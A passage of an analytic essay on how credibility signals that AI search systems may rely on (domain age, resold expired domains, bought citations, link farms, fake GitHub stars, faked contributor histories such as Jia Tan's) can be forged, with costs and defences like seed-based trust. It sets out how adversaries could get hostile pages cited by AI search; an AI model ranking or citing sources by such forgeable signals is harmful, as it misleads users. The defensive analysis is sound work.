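Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, measured how old malicious domains were when they first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that combines many security scanners. They collected 1.52 million domains that first appeared there between January and May 2026 and that at least five scanners had flagged. They classified about 1.36 million of these as attack domains, meaning that criminals had registered the domains themselves. For the 1,158,280 attack domains with usable dates, they counted the days from registration to first appearance.

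The median attack domain appeared 60 days after registration. About 30% appeared within a week and 90% within 403 days, or about 13 months.

If *S* is the share of honest sites that are more than 13 months old, the likelihood ratio for an address that old is *S*/0.10.

But the 10% is too low for this purpose. Mashood and Nabeel classified every domain that was at least three years old as a legitimate site that criminals had compromised, and left these 159,291 domains out of the age figures. Many probably were hacked sites, but some may have been old domains that criminals had bought, and a page on either kind is equally untrustworthy. With these domains included, about 275,000 of 1.32 million, or 21%, were older than 13 months.

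The study has no comparison group of honest sites, so *S* is unknown. The table shows the ratio for three assumed values.

| Assumed share of honest sites older than 13 months | Ratio if 10% of hostile sites are that old | Ratio if 21% are |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 4.5 |

At a likelihood ratio of 3.8, a reader who starts at even odds that a site is honest ends up 79% confident that it is. Age is therefore moderately good evidence against ordinary abuse, provided that most honest sites are old. The honest sites a model would retrieve are probably older than the average registered domain, because a new site takes time to rank well in searches.

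A low domain age is weaker evidence of hostility than it may seem. MacFie (2026), summarising a report by the consultancy Interisle, writes that people registered nearly 85 million names in 2025 under generic suffixes such as .com, and that more than 8.4 million of these, about one in ten, were on blocklists by May 2026. Blocklists miss some hostile sites, but a model that rejected every new domain would still exclude many honest sites.

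The figures also mainly cover phishing, malware and fraud, which victims and security companies have strong reasons to report. A site that publishes false news without infecting computers can stay up much longer. The Pravda network has been publishing since at least June 2023, so its older domains would easily pass a 13-month test.

### The price of a used name

In the first half of 2026, Infoblox counted about 65,000 lapsed domains re-registered each day, about a fifth of all new registrations. The count excludes sales made before a domain is deleted, which are the most likely to preserve its creation date.

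Most of this trade is probably harmless. SIDN, which runs the Dutch suffix .nl, notes in *Used domain names are valuable* that an established name can help a new business find customers and that some buyers hope to resell at a profit. Infoblox once let one of its internal addresses lapse by mistake, and the new owner asked for $40,000 to return it. Infoblox could not determine what share of re-registered names end up in active use, let alone criminal use.

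Infoblox's *$7 Million in Expired Domains Fuel a Streaming Empire* (2026) estimates the spending of one criminal buyer, a group it calls Sable Squirrel, which controls more than 10,000 domains. Most of them carry pirated football broadcasts that steer viewers to gambling sites, and several hundred also send commands to computers infected with malware. The group's purchases include the former domains of a General Electric health campaign, a French football club, a Brazilian community bank and a long-running policy blog. Some of its domains once belonged to US government agencies and major charities (Infoblox, 2026).

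Infoblox estimates that Sable Squirrel has spent more than $7 million on lapsed names. It confirmed prices for about 160 of them, which cost more than $430,000 in total, or about $2,700 each. At that price, $7 million would buy about 2,600 names. Dividing the $7 million by 10,000 would understate the price at $700 per name, because the 10,000 include thousands of cheap new addresses that imitate the group's own brands. The $2,700 figure is firmer than the $7 million total, which is an extrapolation and could be well off if the 160 names were unusually expensive.

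An adversary that only wants an old creation date can get one by registering a new name and waiting.

| | New .com left unused for 13 months | Used name bought at auction |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About $22 (two years at wholesale) | About $2,700 (Sable Squirrel's average) |
| Time before use | 13 months | Five days (Sable Squirrel's median) |
| What comes with it | A creation date 13 months old | Inbound links, visitors, a familiar name and sometimes an old creation date |

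Waiting for a new domain to age costs less than a hundredth of the $2,700, so most of that money must pay for speed and for the links and visitors that come with a used name. Sable Squirrel started using 24% of its traceable purchases on the day it acquired them and 94% within two weeks, so it evidently values speed.

A buyer that cares only about age can save about $2,670 by registering a new domain and waiting 13 months. Buying the older domain makes sense if the site would earn more than about $205 a month during that wait. An adversary that plans ahead doesn't have this reason to buy. If it registers a few domains every month and leaves them unused, after 13 months it will have a steady supply of 13-month-old domains at about $22 each.

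Domain age alone is therefore very cheap for a patient adversary to forge. As with EV certificates, few criminals have had a reason to forge it, but the 21% would probably rise if language models began to favour older addresses.

### Names that change hands unseen

People trust an old name because they assume that whoever earned its reputation still controls it. In *What's in a Name*, Tadelis (1999) studied what happens when that assumption fails. In his model, a firm's only asset is its name, which sums up its reputation, and customers cannot see when the name changes owner. The model always produces an active market for names, and it has no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names.

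If only good firms bought good names, customers would trust those names completely and pay accordingly. A bad firm that bought one would receive the same high payments until its work revealed its quality, so bad firms would want to buy too. A good firm may even have less use for a bought name, since it can expect to earn a reputation through its own work.

Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, found that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, but better firms cannot set themselves apart by buying better names. An auction price works like any other uniform fee, so the $30,500 shows only that the buyer expected to gain at least that much.

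Hidden sales also reduce the value of domains that were never sold. In a made-up example, a site with a good history is reliable 95% of the time under its original owner and 50% of the time under a new one. If a fifth of such sites have been sold and readers can't tell which, their best estimate for any one site is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. That is nine points too low for the sites that kept their owners and 36 points too high for the ones that were sold. If readers could see the sales, they could use the correct figure for each group.

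Cambridge Analytica doesn't fit the model perfectly, because the scandal that should have made its name worthless made its web address more useful to a buyer. News reports and academic articles about the firm's misconduct linked to its website, and a link can raise a site's search ranking even when the author disapproves of the site. The traffic service Similarweb estimated that the address received about 11,900 visits in September 2023, five years after the firm closed, though Tactical Tech did not check whether the visitors were people or bots.

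### Signs of a new owner

Public registration records used to list the owners of most domains. Registrars now hide many of these names because of European privacy law or because the customer uses a privacy service. Tactical Tech found an old record that listed Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, but the current record was redacted.

The rest of the record still suggested that the owner had changed. The domain's creation date was six years later than the first archived copies of the site. The archive's copies stopped in mid-2019 and resumed in 2020, and the site had moved from servers in the US, Britain and Germany to one in Tokyo that hosted more than 360 other sites. Any one of these could have an innocent explanation, since honest publishers change hosting companies and forget to renew their domains. Together with the advertisements for Japanese medicines on a British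 political consultancy's website, they left little doubt that the domain had a new owner.

Software can make the same comparisons, but some of the data are missing. Registries must publish creation dates for domains with generic suffixes, but many national registries do not publish them. Infoblox warns that a change of registrar does not prove a change of owner. A domain sold before its registration is deleted keeps its original creation date, so the remaining signs of a sale are changes in its servers and content.

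Changes in a site's content after a resale have become harder to spot because language models make it easier for a buyer to keep the site on its old subject. The buyer who revived Cambridge Analytica's site in 2023 relied on the consultancy's old pages, and the advertisements looked out of place beside them. CA Privacy Watch publishes new articles about privacy, a subject that suits the address.

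A cautious system could measure a site's age from the last major break in its record instead of from its first appearance. If the system detected the 2025 sale, Cambridge Analytica's address would be ten months old instead of twelve years. An honest newspaper that changed its hosting and design in the same week might wrongly lose credit for its history, so it would be better to treat a break as a reason to check who runs the site than as proof of abuse.

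### Google's policy on expired domains

Search engines are well placed to make these checks because they keep records of what each address used to publish. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced a policy against "expired domain abuse", which means buying an expired domain and repurposing it mainly to manipulate search rankings, with content of little or no value to users. OnlineDomain's *Google new spam policy* (2024) quotes Google's example of a medical site's old address that now hosts low-quality casino pages. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results, and an owner given a manual penalty can ask Google to reconsider.

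A few weeks earlier, *WIRED* had reported a similar case. The *Clayton County Register*, a small Iowa newspaper, had merged with a neighbouring paper, and its old web address now hosted garbled, apparently AI-generated articles about shares. One of them had appeared in Google's news results under the newspaper's name.

In principle, the policy raises the cost of forgery more for used domains than for new ones, because a spammer whose $5 domain disappears from Google loses almost nothing, while the buyer of a $30,500 domain could lose most of its value. How much this deters buyers depends on how often Google catches offenders, which no study seems to have measured. Search Engine Journal's *An In-Depth Look At Google Spam Policies Updates And What Changed* (2024) reports that Google aimed to reduce "unhelpful" content by 40%, but that was a target for the whole March update, not a result for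 expired domains.

The trade has continued since then. Sable Squirrel made only about 3% of its confirmed purchases in the second half of 2023, before Google's policy, then bought more in 2024 and 2025. It made about 12% in May 2026 alone, ahead of the football World Cup. Sable Squirrel may be a poor test of the policy because it also finds viewers through social media and advertisements. NewsGuard (2026) had identified more than 3,000 AI content farms by March 2026, but its total does not show how many used expired addresses.

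A buyer can also avoid the policy's wording by acquiring a news site before its domain expires. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated Brown Brothers Media, which bought legitimate news sites and filled them with AI-generated text, plagiarised material and articles credited to invented writers. Its owners said the sites received 50 million page views a month. Google announced a separate policy on mass-produced content in March 2024 that could cover such sites. However, the owners' figure, if accurate, suggests that the sites were still finding readers two and a half years later.

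Publicity affected Brown Brothers Media more quickly than it affected CA Privacy Watch. On 30 September, 13 days after their first article, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that the company had stopped publishing, at least for the time being. Exposure may have had a greater effect on it because it had a known name and a group of working sites to protect.

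## Bought citations in Google Scholar and the worth of inbound links

An old web address can sell for thousands of dollars, largely because other sites still link to it. A link adds credibility for much the same reason an academic citation does, because somebody else has chosen to point readers to the source. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how hard citations are to forge in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*. They invented a researcher at a fictional university and bought 50 citations to that researcher's papers for $300.

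### Fifty citations for $300

Google Scholar is a search engine for academic work that also totals each author's citations. Ibrahim and colleagues asked more than 30,000 staff at ten leading universities how they assess candidates for jobs and promotion, and 574 replied. Most of them considered citation counts, and over 60% of those who did got the counts mainly from Google Scholar. The response rate was about 2%, so the exact shares are uncertain, but some people who hire academics clearly rely on these numbers.

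The team first got citations for free. They had ChatGPT write 20 papers about fake news, each citing only the others, and posted them on three websites where academics share papers: Authorea, OSF and ResearchGate. They couldn't open an account on a fourth, arXiv, which required an email address from a recognised institution or an endorsement from another scientist. Google Scholar credited the invented researcher with 380 citations and listed them as the 36th most cited author on fake news. It also indexed papers that appeared only in the other papers' reference lists. Citations grow much faster than the number of papers, because 20 papers that all cite one another contain 380 citations and 100 such papers contain 9,900.

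Bought citations look more like genuine support because they come from other people's papers. The seller charged $300 for 50 or $500 for 100 and promised delivery within 45 days. An order of 50 arrived in full and on time, from five papers, four of them in one special issue of a journal that mainly covers chemistry. Four papers appeared after 33 days and the last after 40. Two of the five had reference lists but never cited any of the listed works in the text. The papers also included batches of references to other authors, so the seller apparently spread the cost of each paper over several customers.

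Google Scholar can keep counting a citation after the paper it came from is gone, so a forger can delete the fake papers and keep the citations. Authorea deleted the invented researcher's account and papers after two weeks, but Google Scholar went on counting the citations from those papers. The researchers also examined five real authors with highly suspicious records. Of the papers that cited these authors, 32% had disappeared from the sites that once hosted them, but their citations still counted. The study does not report how long the bought citations lasted.

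Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas uploaded six documents under a made-up researcher's name to a university website, as they describe in *The Google Scholar Experiment* (2013). The documents cited everything the three researchers' own group had published, and one member's citation count rose from 862 to 1,297, according to *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012). Google does not appear to have closed this route since either experiment.

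Paper mills are companies that fabricate papers for customers. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* cites estimates that they have produced more than 400,000 suspected fake papers in 20 years and earn tens of millions of dollars a year. The mills often cite their own papers in the ones they fabricate. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* reports an analysis of 416 retracted papers. Over 90% of them came from three mills in China, and more than 40% of those cited one another.

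Stricter databases exclude more bought citations. Scopus includes only journals that an advisory board has approved. When Ibrahim and colleagues searched it for the five suspicious authors' citations from their peak years, 96% were missing, compared with 43% for similar authors with normal records. However, the five were extreme cases, and the seller claimed that 14 of the 22 journals it worked with were in Scopus.

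The researchers also propose a score for flagging suspicious authors, the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite the author at least *n* times. The highest score among 900 randomly chosen authors was 25, while the five suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45. A buyer could avoid a high score by spreading the citations over more papers, but the seller would then have to produce more papers and would presumably charge more.

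### How links become a score

Search engines face the same problem with links. The best-known way to turn links into a score is PageRank, which Google's founders developed in the 1990s. Imagine someone who wanders the web at random. At each step they have an 80% chance of following one of the links on the page and a 20% chance of jumping to a page picked at random from the whole network. A page's score is the share of time they spend on it in the long run. In a network of *N* pages, the score of page *p* is

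*r*(*p*) = 0.2/*N* + 0.8 × Σ *r*(*q*)/*d*(*q*),

where the sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, and *d*(*q*) is the number of links on *q*. A link is therefore worth more if it comes from a page with a high score and few other links.

In a network of four pages, a newspaper links to a university and a blog, and both link back. A hostile site also links to the newspaper, but no page links to the hostile site, so it scores only 0.2/4, or 5%. The newspaper scores 0.05 + 0.8 × (0.239 + 0.239 + 0.05), or about 47%.

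Now the hostile site's owner creates nine supporting pages that link to it, and replaces the site's link to the newspaper with links to those nine pages.

| Page | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 47% | 11% |
| University | 24% | 6% |
| Blog | 24% | 6% |
| Hostile site | 5% | 35% |
| Nine supporting pages together | – | 42% |

The hostile site now scores three times as high as the newspaper, although no honest page links to it. One owner has ten of the 13 pages, so on average ten of every 13 random jumps land on that owner's pages, and the wanderer can leave them only by jumping again. These pages therefore hold 77% of the total score. If the owner had 997 pages instead of ten, they would hold 99.7%.

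A link farm is a group of pages that exists to raise another page's score. Farooq (2019), in *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*, lists other ways to collect links, such as swapping them with other spammers, posting them in blog comments, or publishing something useful that honest sites will link to and hiding links to the spam page inside it. Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*, write that the simple version of PageRank in this example is so easy to exploit that Google probably never ranked search results with it.

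### Why treating every site alike fails

A cleverer formula would not solve the problem. In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation measure can resist Sybil identities, except trivial measures, such as one that gives everybody the same score. A measure is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on who the participants are.

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, distinguish two kinds of resistance in this theorem. Under the first, nobody can create an identity that scores higher than they did alone. Under the second, nobody can create an identity that overtakes a participant who used to rank above them.

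The theorem holds because an adversary could copy the entire network, page by page and link by link. The copy of the newspaper would have links from the copies of the university and the blog, in the same pattern as the original. A symmetric measure has to give both newspapers the same score, and the same is true of every other page and its copy, so the adversary always owns a page with the top score. Farach-Colton and colleagues use the same construction to show that an adversary can capture half of the total score without buying any existing pages. In practice, nobody needs to copy the whole web, as the nine supporting pages show.

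The term "Sybil attack" comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), a paper about networks of computers that store files or run calculations for one another. It opens with a line from Donath's work on Usenet, that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". The networks it describes guard against faulty members by giving the same task to several computers, which is useless if one person controls all of them.

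Douceur showed that, under realistic conditions, strangers on a network cannot prove they are separate people unless a central authority vouches for them. Requiring each of them to complete a demanding calculation doesn't help much, because someone with ten times the minimum computing power can pass as ten people. Recommendations don't work either. If a network admits anyone whom three members recommend, an adversary with three accepted identities can use them to admit any number of others. Counting links has the same weakness, since each link is a kind of recommendation.

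### Starting from a trusted site

Cheng and Friedman also proved that some measures can resist Sybil identities if they calculate trust outward from a chosen starting point. Copying the network then fails because these measures still calculate trust from the original starting point, not its copy.

One such measure is maximum flow, which treats each link as a pipe that can carry one unit of water and scores a site by how much water can reach it from the starting point. If only one honest page links to the adversary's sites, none of them can score above one, however many links the adversary adds between its own pages. But each site can still score one, so a hundred Sybil identities can collect a hundred times as much reputation in total, as Stannat and colleagues point out. On the web, a single careless link could therefore put several of an adversary's sites into the same set of search results.

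*Anduin* (2026) applies maximum flow to markets in which AI agents buy services from one another. A seller's score can never exceed the amount the buyer has already spent with sellers it knows, so fake customers cannot raise it past that limit. But sellers who reach the limit all tie, so the buyer can't rank them.

In another version of PageRank, every random jump returns to a trusted page. The next table shows the scores when that page is the newspaper.

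| Page | No honest page links to the hostile site | The blog links to it, without supporting pages | The blog links to it, with nine supporting pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 56% | 51% | 38% |
| University | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| Blog | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| Hostile site | 0% | 8% | 17% |
| Nine supporting pages together | 0% | – | 14% |

The hostile site scores zero without a link from an honest page, however large its link farm. Once the blog links to it, the supporting pages double its score and lift it above the university, so this version of PageRank isn't fully Sybil-proof. *MeritRank* (2022) likewise finds that Sybil identities can pick up reputation from measures of this kind. But the gain is capped because the wanderer can reach the hostile site only through the blog, so nine thousand supporting pages would also leave it at 17%.

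According to Farach-Colton and colleagues, if the chance of a jump is *ε* and an adversary takes over a page with score *x*, the adversary's pages can end up with a combined score of at most about *x*/*ε*. With *ε* at 0.2, taking over a page with 0.01% of the total score yields at most 0.05%. To gain more, the adversary has to take over a more important page, and a search engine can make that harder by watching important pages closely.

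In 2004 Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed a practical form of this idea called TrustRank. People inspect a few sites and choose the reputable ones as a trusted seed set. Software then passes trust along links from the seeds, with less trust reaching sites further away. According to Farach-Colton and colleagues, Google ran PageRank separately starting from each of several trusted pages, gave each site the lowest of its scores, and rescaled the results to total 100%. A single starting point exaggerates the importance of its neighbours, and taking the lowest score largely corrects for this.

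The choice of seeds matters as much as the formula. Several defences assume that honest sites link densely to one another and rarely to Sybil identities. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that some of these defences can be defeated by attacks at the edge of the network, where honest sites have few links. A seed set of large English-language newspapers would also give little trust to an honest local site in Estonia.

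*DomainHarvester* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2025) describes a system for finding obscure but legitimate sites through links from vetted sites, called seeds. Each week it collects the domains that the seeds link to. It drops any domain that has changed the servers responsible for its address, has an expired website certificate, has gone offline or has lost more than half of its links from the seeds. A machine-learning model then removes others that look doubtful. The resulting global list shared only 4% of its domains with six lists of popular sites, and a list built from local seeds shared 0.1%.

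Dropping sites that lose links is a sensible precaution because it lets the operators of vetted sites withdraw their trust. But Chiba and colleagues were looking for sites free of obviously malicious activity, such as phishing, so a propaganda site with working certificates and a link from a vetted site could stay on the list.

### What a trusted link costs

The number of links to a site is very weak evidence of its credibility, because links are cheap to make. Nine linking .com addresses cost about $99 a year at wholesale, and nine pages under one address cost almost nothing. To get a link from a trusted site, an adversary has to fool, pay or hack the person who controls it.

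Some site owners sell links openly. Others run private blog networks, groups of sites under one owner that pose as unrelated blogs and link to paying customers. Search engines penalise both practices, so buyers and sellers hide their deals and reliable prices are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from similar markets. Ibrahim and colleagues paid $6 per citation, while the criminal group Sable Squirrel paid an average of about $2,700 for a lapsed domain and whatever links still pointed to it. The two purchases differ in many ways, but citations were cheap partly because Google Scholar counted almost any document, so the seller didn't have to persuade a respected editor.

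Getting a link by honestly persuading an editor also costs money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pitching an article containing a link takes $5 of someone's time and one editor in a hundred accepts. Each link then costs $500. If a language model writes the pitches for 5 cents each, the cost per link falls to $5. It rises again only if editors become more selective, which would also make it harder for honest newcomers to get a link.

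An adversary may also get links from trusted sites without paying for them. In 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue documented links to the Pravda network from mainstream websites and Wikipedia pages. A writer who needs a source for an obscure claim may cite the first page that matches it, so mass publication can produce such links as a by-product. A careless link damages a seed-based system as much as a paid one.

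Some of these links may be rebuttals, which PageRank counts as support. Critics have exploited this deliberately with what Farooq describes as "Google bombs", in which many people link to the same page with the same words. Farooq's example is a 2006 search for "miserable failure" that returned pages associated with George W. Bush.

Language models make this problem easier to solve because they can classify the sentence around a link as endorsing, doubting or debunking the linked page. A system could then pass on trust only through endorsements, and treat a rebuttal from a trusted site as evidence against the page. It would still pass on trust when a careless writer endorses a false story in good faith.

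### Which sites AI search cites

Inbound links help an adversary only if AI search uses them. AI search companies don't publish how their systems choose sources, so researchers compare the sites that AI search cites with those that ordinary search ranks highly.

Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, sent about 4,700 queries to Google's ordinary search and five AI search systems in September 2025. On average, 53% of the domains that Google's AI Overviews cited were absent from the top ten ordinary results, and 27% from the top 100. When GPT-4o could choose whether to search, its links hardly overlapped with the ordinary results.

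The AI systems also cited slightly less popular sites. Of the sites in Google's ordinary results, 89% were among the million most visited domains, compared with 81% to 86% for the AI systems. But the AI systems differed too much for one conclusion to cover them all. Among sites in the top million, the median popularity rank ranged from 1,124 for GPT-4o with optional search to 5,647 for Perplexity's Sonar, compared with 2,352 for ordinary Google search.

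Other comparisons also found that the sources differ, but the size of the difference varies. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's audit of 55,393 queries, in which nearly 30% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results. This is well below Kirsten's 53%, perhaps because a first page now contains more than ten links. On medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in the top five ordinary results.

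It is less clear whether the change makes the sources better or worse. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) finds that the domains cited in 7,583 overviews score higher for credibility than the other results on the same pages. *Does the Citation Matter?* finds that AI Overviews on medical questions cite commercial health publishers more often than ordinary search does, and hospitals, universities and government health services less often. Both results can be true, since an average over all subjects can hide a decline in one.

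None of these comparisons measured inbound links directly. Popularity is only a rough substitute, because a site can have many visitors but few links from trusted sources. AI search could also rely on links even when its results overlap little with ordinary ones, because a system may turn one question into several searches, each with its own top ten that may depend partly on links.

One comparison does suggest that AI search favors what other people publish about a subject. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) divided sources on consumer products and software into a brand's own pages, social media and "earned" coverage by third parties. For consumer electronics in the United States, earned coverage made up 92.1% of AI search's sources but about half of Google's. An adversary therefore has reason to pose as an independent reviewer or pay one. But AI search can select a third party's article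 for its text alone, so this preference need not depend on inbound links.

Links probably matter most when pages are retrieved from the search index, since the model usually isn't given link data. A hostile page without links from trusted sites may never reach the model when a question has thousands of relevant pages, but it may get through in a data void, where there are few.

*Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared 108 queries about popular subjects with 108 about niche ones. On niche subjects, the AI systems tended to rely on the same small group of sites rather than move closer to Google's ranking. An adversary whose site joined this group could appear in several systems' answers.

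Researchers could test this directly by giving AI search systems pairs of equally relevant pages, one with links from trusted sites and one without, and counting how often the systems cite each. Developers could also have the search software give the model two things it now lacks: the number of steps between a page and the nearest trusted seed, and the sentence in which a trusted site links to the page. The model could then distinguish a page that Reuters recommends from one that Reuters debunks, and both from a page that only its owner's other sites mention.

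## Jia Tan, Margaux Blanchard and the faking of a track record

Employers on Freelancer.com relied more on track records once AI could write the cover letters. An adversary can sometimes buy a track record along with an old domain name. Building a false one from nothing takes longer, and the work involved varies widely. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed to a piece of software for more than two years before sabotaging it in 2024. Somebody using the name Margaux Blanchard took only about four months in 2025 to place at least seven apparently AI-written articles in six publications.

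Most of that difference comes from what other people checked. A record of presence, such as posts, bylines or followers, shows that a name has been active, while a record of checked claims shows that someone able to find mistakes looked for them and the work held up. The two look the same at a glance because both are long lists of items under one name.

### Twenty-eight months of useful work

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and many Linux systems depend on it. Lasse Collin, who maintained it in 2021, described it as an unpaid hobby project. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, reconstructs how Jia Tan won Collin's trust.

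| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless change to the project's mailing list |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin adds one of Jia Tan's changes to the software |
| April to June 2022 | Two other names complain about slow progress and urge Collin to hand over the project |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan is changing the code directly, without going through Collin |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a new version of the software for the first time |
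| 23 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds hidden malicious code |
| 28–29 March 2024 | The developer Andres Freund reports the code, first privately and then in public |

Jia Tan took 14 months to gain direct access to the code and waited almost 14 more before using it to add malicious code. Freund found the malicious code five weeks later, after it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux systems. It would have let the attacker run commands on certain Linux computers without logging in.

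The changes before 2024 were mostly real improvements, and Collin reviewed many of them, so Jia Tan's track record was largely one of checked work. But the two people who complained were probably invented, since their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. Collin had told the mailing list that he was short of time and had long-term mental health problems, and within three weeks he was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". A few emails from names with no history seem to have sped up a promotion that Jia Tan's own work had only partly earned.

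### Seven articles in six publications

Margaux Blanchard's record contained almost nothing that anyone had checked. In the *Press Gazette* article *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, Tobitt (2025) reported that the byline had appeared since April in *Wired*, *Business Insider*, SFGate, *Index on Censorship*, *Cone Magazine* and Naked Politics. Most of the articles quoted named people whom Tobitt could not trace. For example, *Wired*'s feature on couples who marry inside video games quoted a Chicago wedding officiant who does not seem to exist.

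Blanchard's earlier bylines helped her sell later articles. One editor wrote that she had sent him a pitch with two scholarly papers, after pasting her name over the real authors' names. He turned her down, but told *Press Gazette* that he might have believed her if he had seen the bylines she collected later.

*How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer* (Roush, 2025) reports that *Wired* published the article on 7 May and first became suspicious over the next several days, when Blanchard could not supply the details its payment system required. An editor then ran the text through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably human. Only a closer look at the story's details showed that it was fabricated. *Wired* admitted that the article had not gone through a proper fact-check or a senior editor, in a statement quoted by Tobitt in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check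 process’*.

*Wired* removed the article two weeks after publishing it, with a note that it did not meet editorial standards. The note did not mention fabrication, so other editors had little warning. Blanchard was still pitching in August, when she offered the magazine *Dispatch* a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado that supposedly trained death investigators. *Dispatch*'s editor, Jacob Furedi, could not find any such town. He asked to see the public records she said she had requested. She ignored the question, and he alerted *Press Gazette*, which published its findings on 21 August.

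Furedi's check took a web search and a few emails. It worked because a town is easy to look up. Blanchard had mostly written about private people's experiences, which an editor cannot easily confirm or refute, so twenty more articles of that kind would not have made the track record better evidence.

The fees Blanchard earned may have covered the cost of the fabrication. *Index on Censorship* paid Blanchard, as did Naked Politics, which paid £75. *Business Insider* reportedly pays $230 for a commission, though nobody has confirmed that Blanchard received it. If a language model wrote the articles, each one could earn a fee and serve as a credential for the next.

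### Ten cents for a star

Programmers often judge unfamiliar software by its stars on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. A star is like a "like" on social media, given with one click by someone who may never have used the software. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) found sellers charging from 10 cents to about $2 a star in July 2024, some of whom promised delivery within hours. One malicious project in the study had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake and would have cost about $11 at the lowest price.

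The researchers searched GitHub's public activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. One was an account that gave a single star and then did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that kept starring the same projects within the same 30-day periods, as a seller's accounts must do to deliver stars on time. The search flagged 6.0 million stars on 26,254 projects.

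Fake accounts also star popular projects as camouflage, so the researchers kept only projects where suspicious stars made up most of the stars gained in at least one month and more than a tenth of all stars. That left 18,617 projects with 3.8 million suspicious stars. Some may be false alarms, but 90% of the projects had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample. In July 2024, the worst month, about one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars had apparently bought some.

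Fake stars attracted few real ones. A 1% rise in a project's real stars was followed by 0.36% more real stars the next month, while a 1% rise in fake stars was followed by only 0.07% more. After two months, fake stars were associated with slightly fewer real ones. The fake stars may not have caused that decline, since people who buy stars may also neglect their software. The decline would matter little to most buyers, because about 84% of the projects were active for less than ten days. Many of those that disappeared had names suggesting pirated software or game cheats, which criminals use as bait for malware.

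At least one owner waited longer. A project with 197 suspected fake stars looked like ordinary machine-learning code for six months before somebody added a link to malware. A year later, 175 of those stars were still there.

Most of the accounts in these campaigns did little except give stars. They rarely reported faults, proposed changes or commented, which took more effort to fake than stars in 2024. At the time, a reader could have learned more from a project's discussions than from its star count. But *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), which studies the effects of AI-generated contributions, warns that if AI tools judge whether contributors are genuinely engaged, other AI tools may fake the engagement just as easily.

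Models can also misjudge a project by its presentation. To check their own categorization of projects, He and colleagues had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, categorize them too. The model mostly agreed with them, but missed some of the better-disguised malicious projects whose documentation looked legitimate.

### Why honest newcomers pay

Blanchard could presumably have started again under another name the day after *Press Gazette* exposed her. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed how everyone else is affected when people can easily change names.

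In their model, a large number of players meet in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each, and two who cheat get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. Everyone can see the past moves made under each name, but a player can take a new name at any time. A fraction *α* of the players leaves after each round, and the same number of newcomers arrive.

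If names were permanent, the players could cooperate almost all the time by punishing anyone who had cheated in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can take the extra point and return as a newcomer. Established players therefore have to treat newcomers badly enough that starting again isn't worthwhile. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". An established player sometimes cheats a newcomer, who has to put up with it.

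The average score per round is then about

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*),

compared with 1 if everybody cooperated. When a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds, and the average score falls to 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. It would be kinder to distrust newcomers only after someone had cheated, but in a large population somebody cheats or slips in almost every round.

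Honest newcomers face delays and extra risk. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the person without a reputation had to send theirs first. In journalism, the Blanchard affair added to the demands on honest beginners. *Wired* says first-time contributors should generally get both a full fact-check and a senior edit, and another editor began asking writers for proof of their interviewees' identity.

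A fee for each name that was high enough to deter rich cheats would also keep out poor honest people. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one certified pseudonym per setting, using cryptography so that even the issuer does not learn who uses which one. An exiled journalist could then build a reputation without revealing their real name, which a public company register would not allow. The scheme would have made it harder for Blanchard to start again, and for one person to invent Jia Tan's supporters. It would not have stopped Jia Tan, who needed only one name, and a state could collect many certificates through its many employees.

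The model also assumes equal stakes in every round, so cheating never gains more than one extra point. Jia Tan accepted the dues in full because the final act of cheating was worth far more than anything before it. Deterring that would require dues about as large as the prize, which hardly any honest volunteer would accept.

### When it pays to spend a reputation

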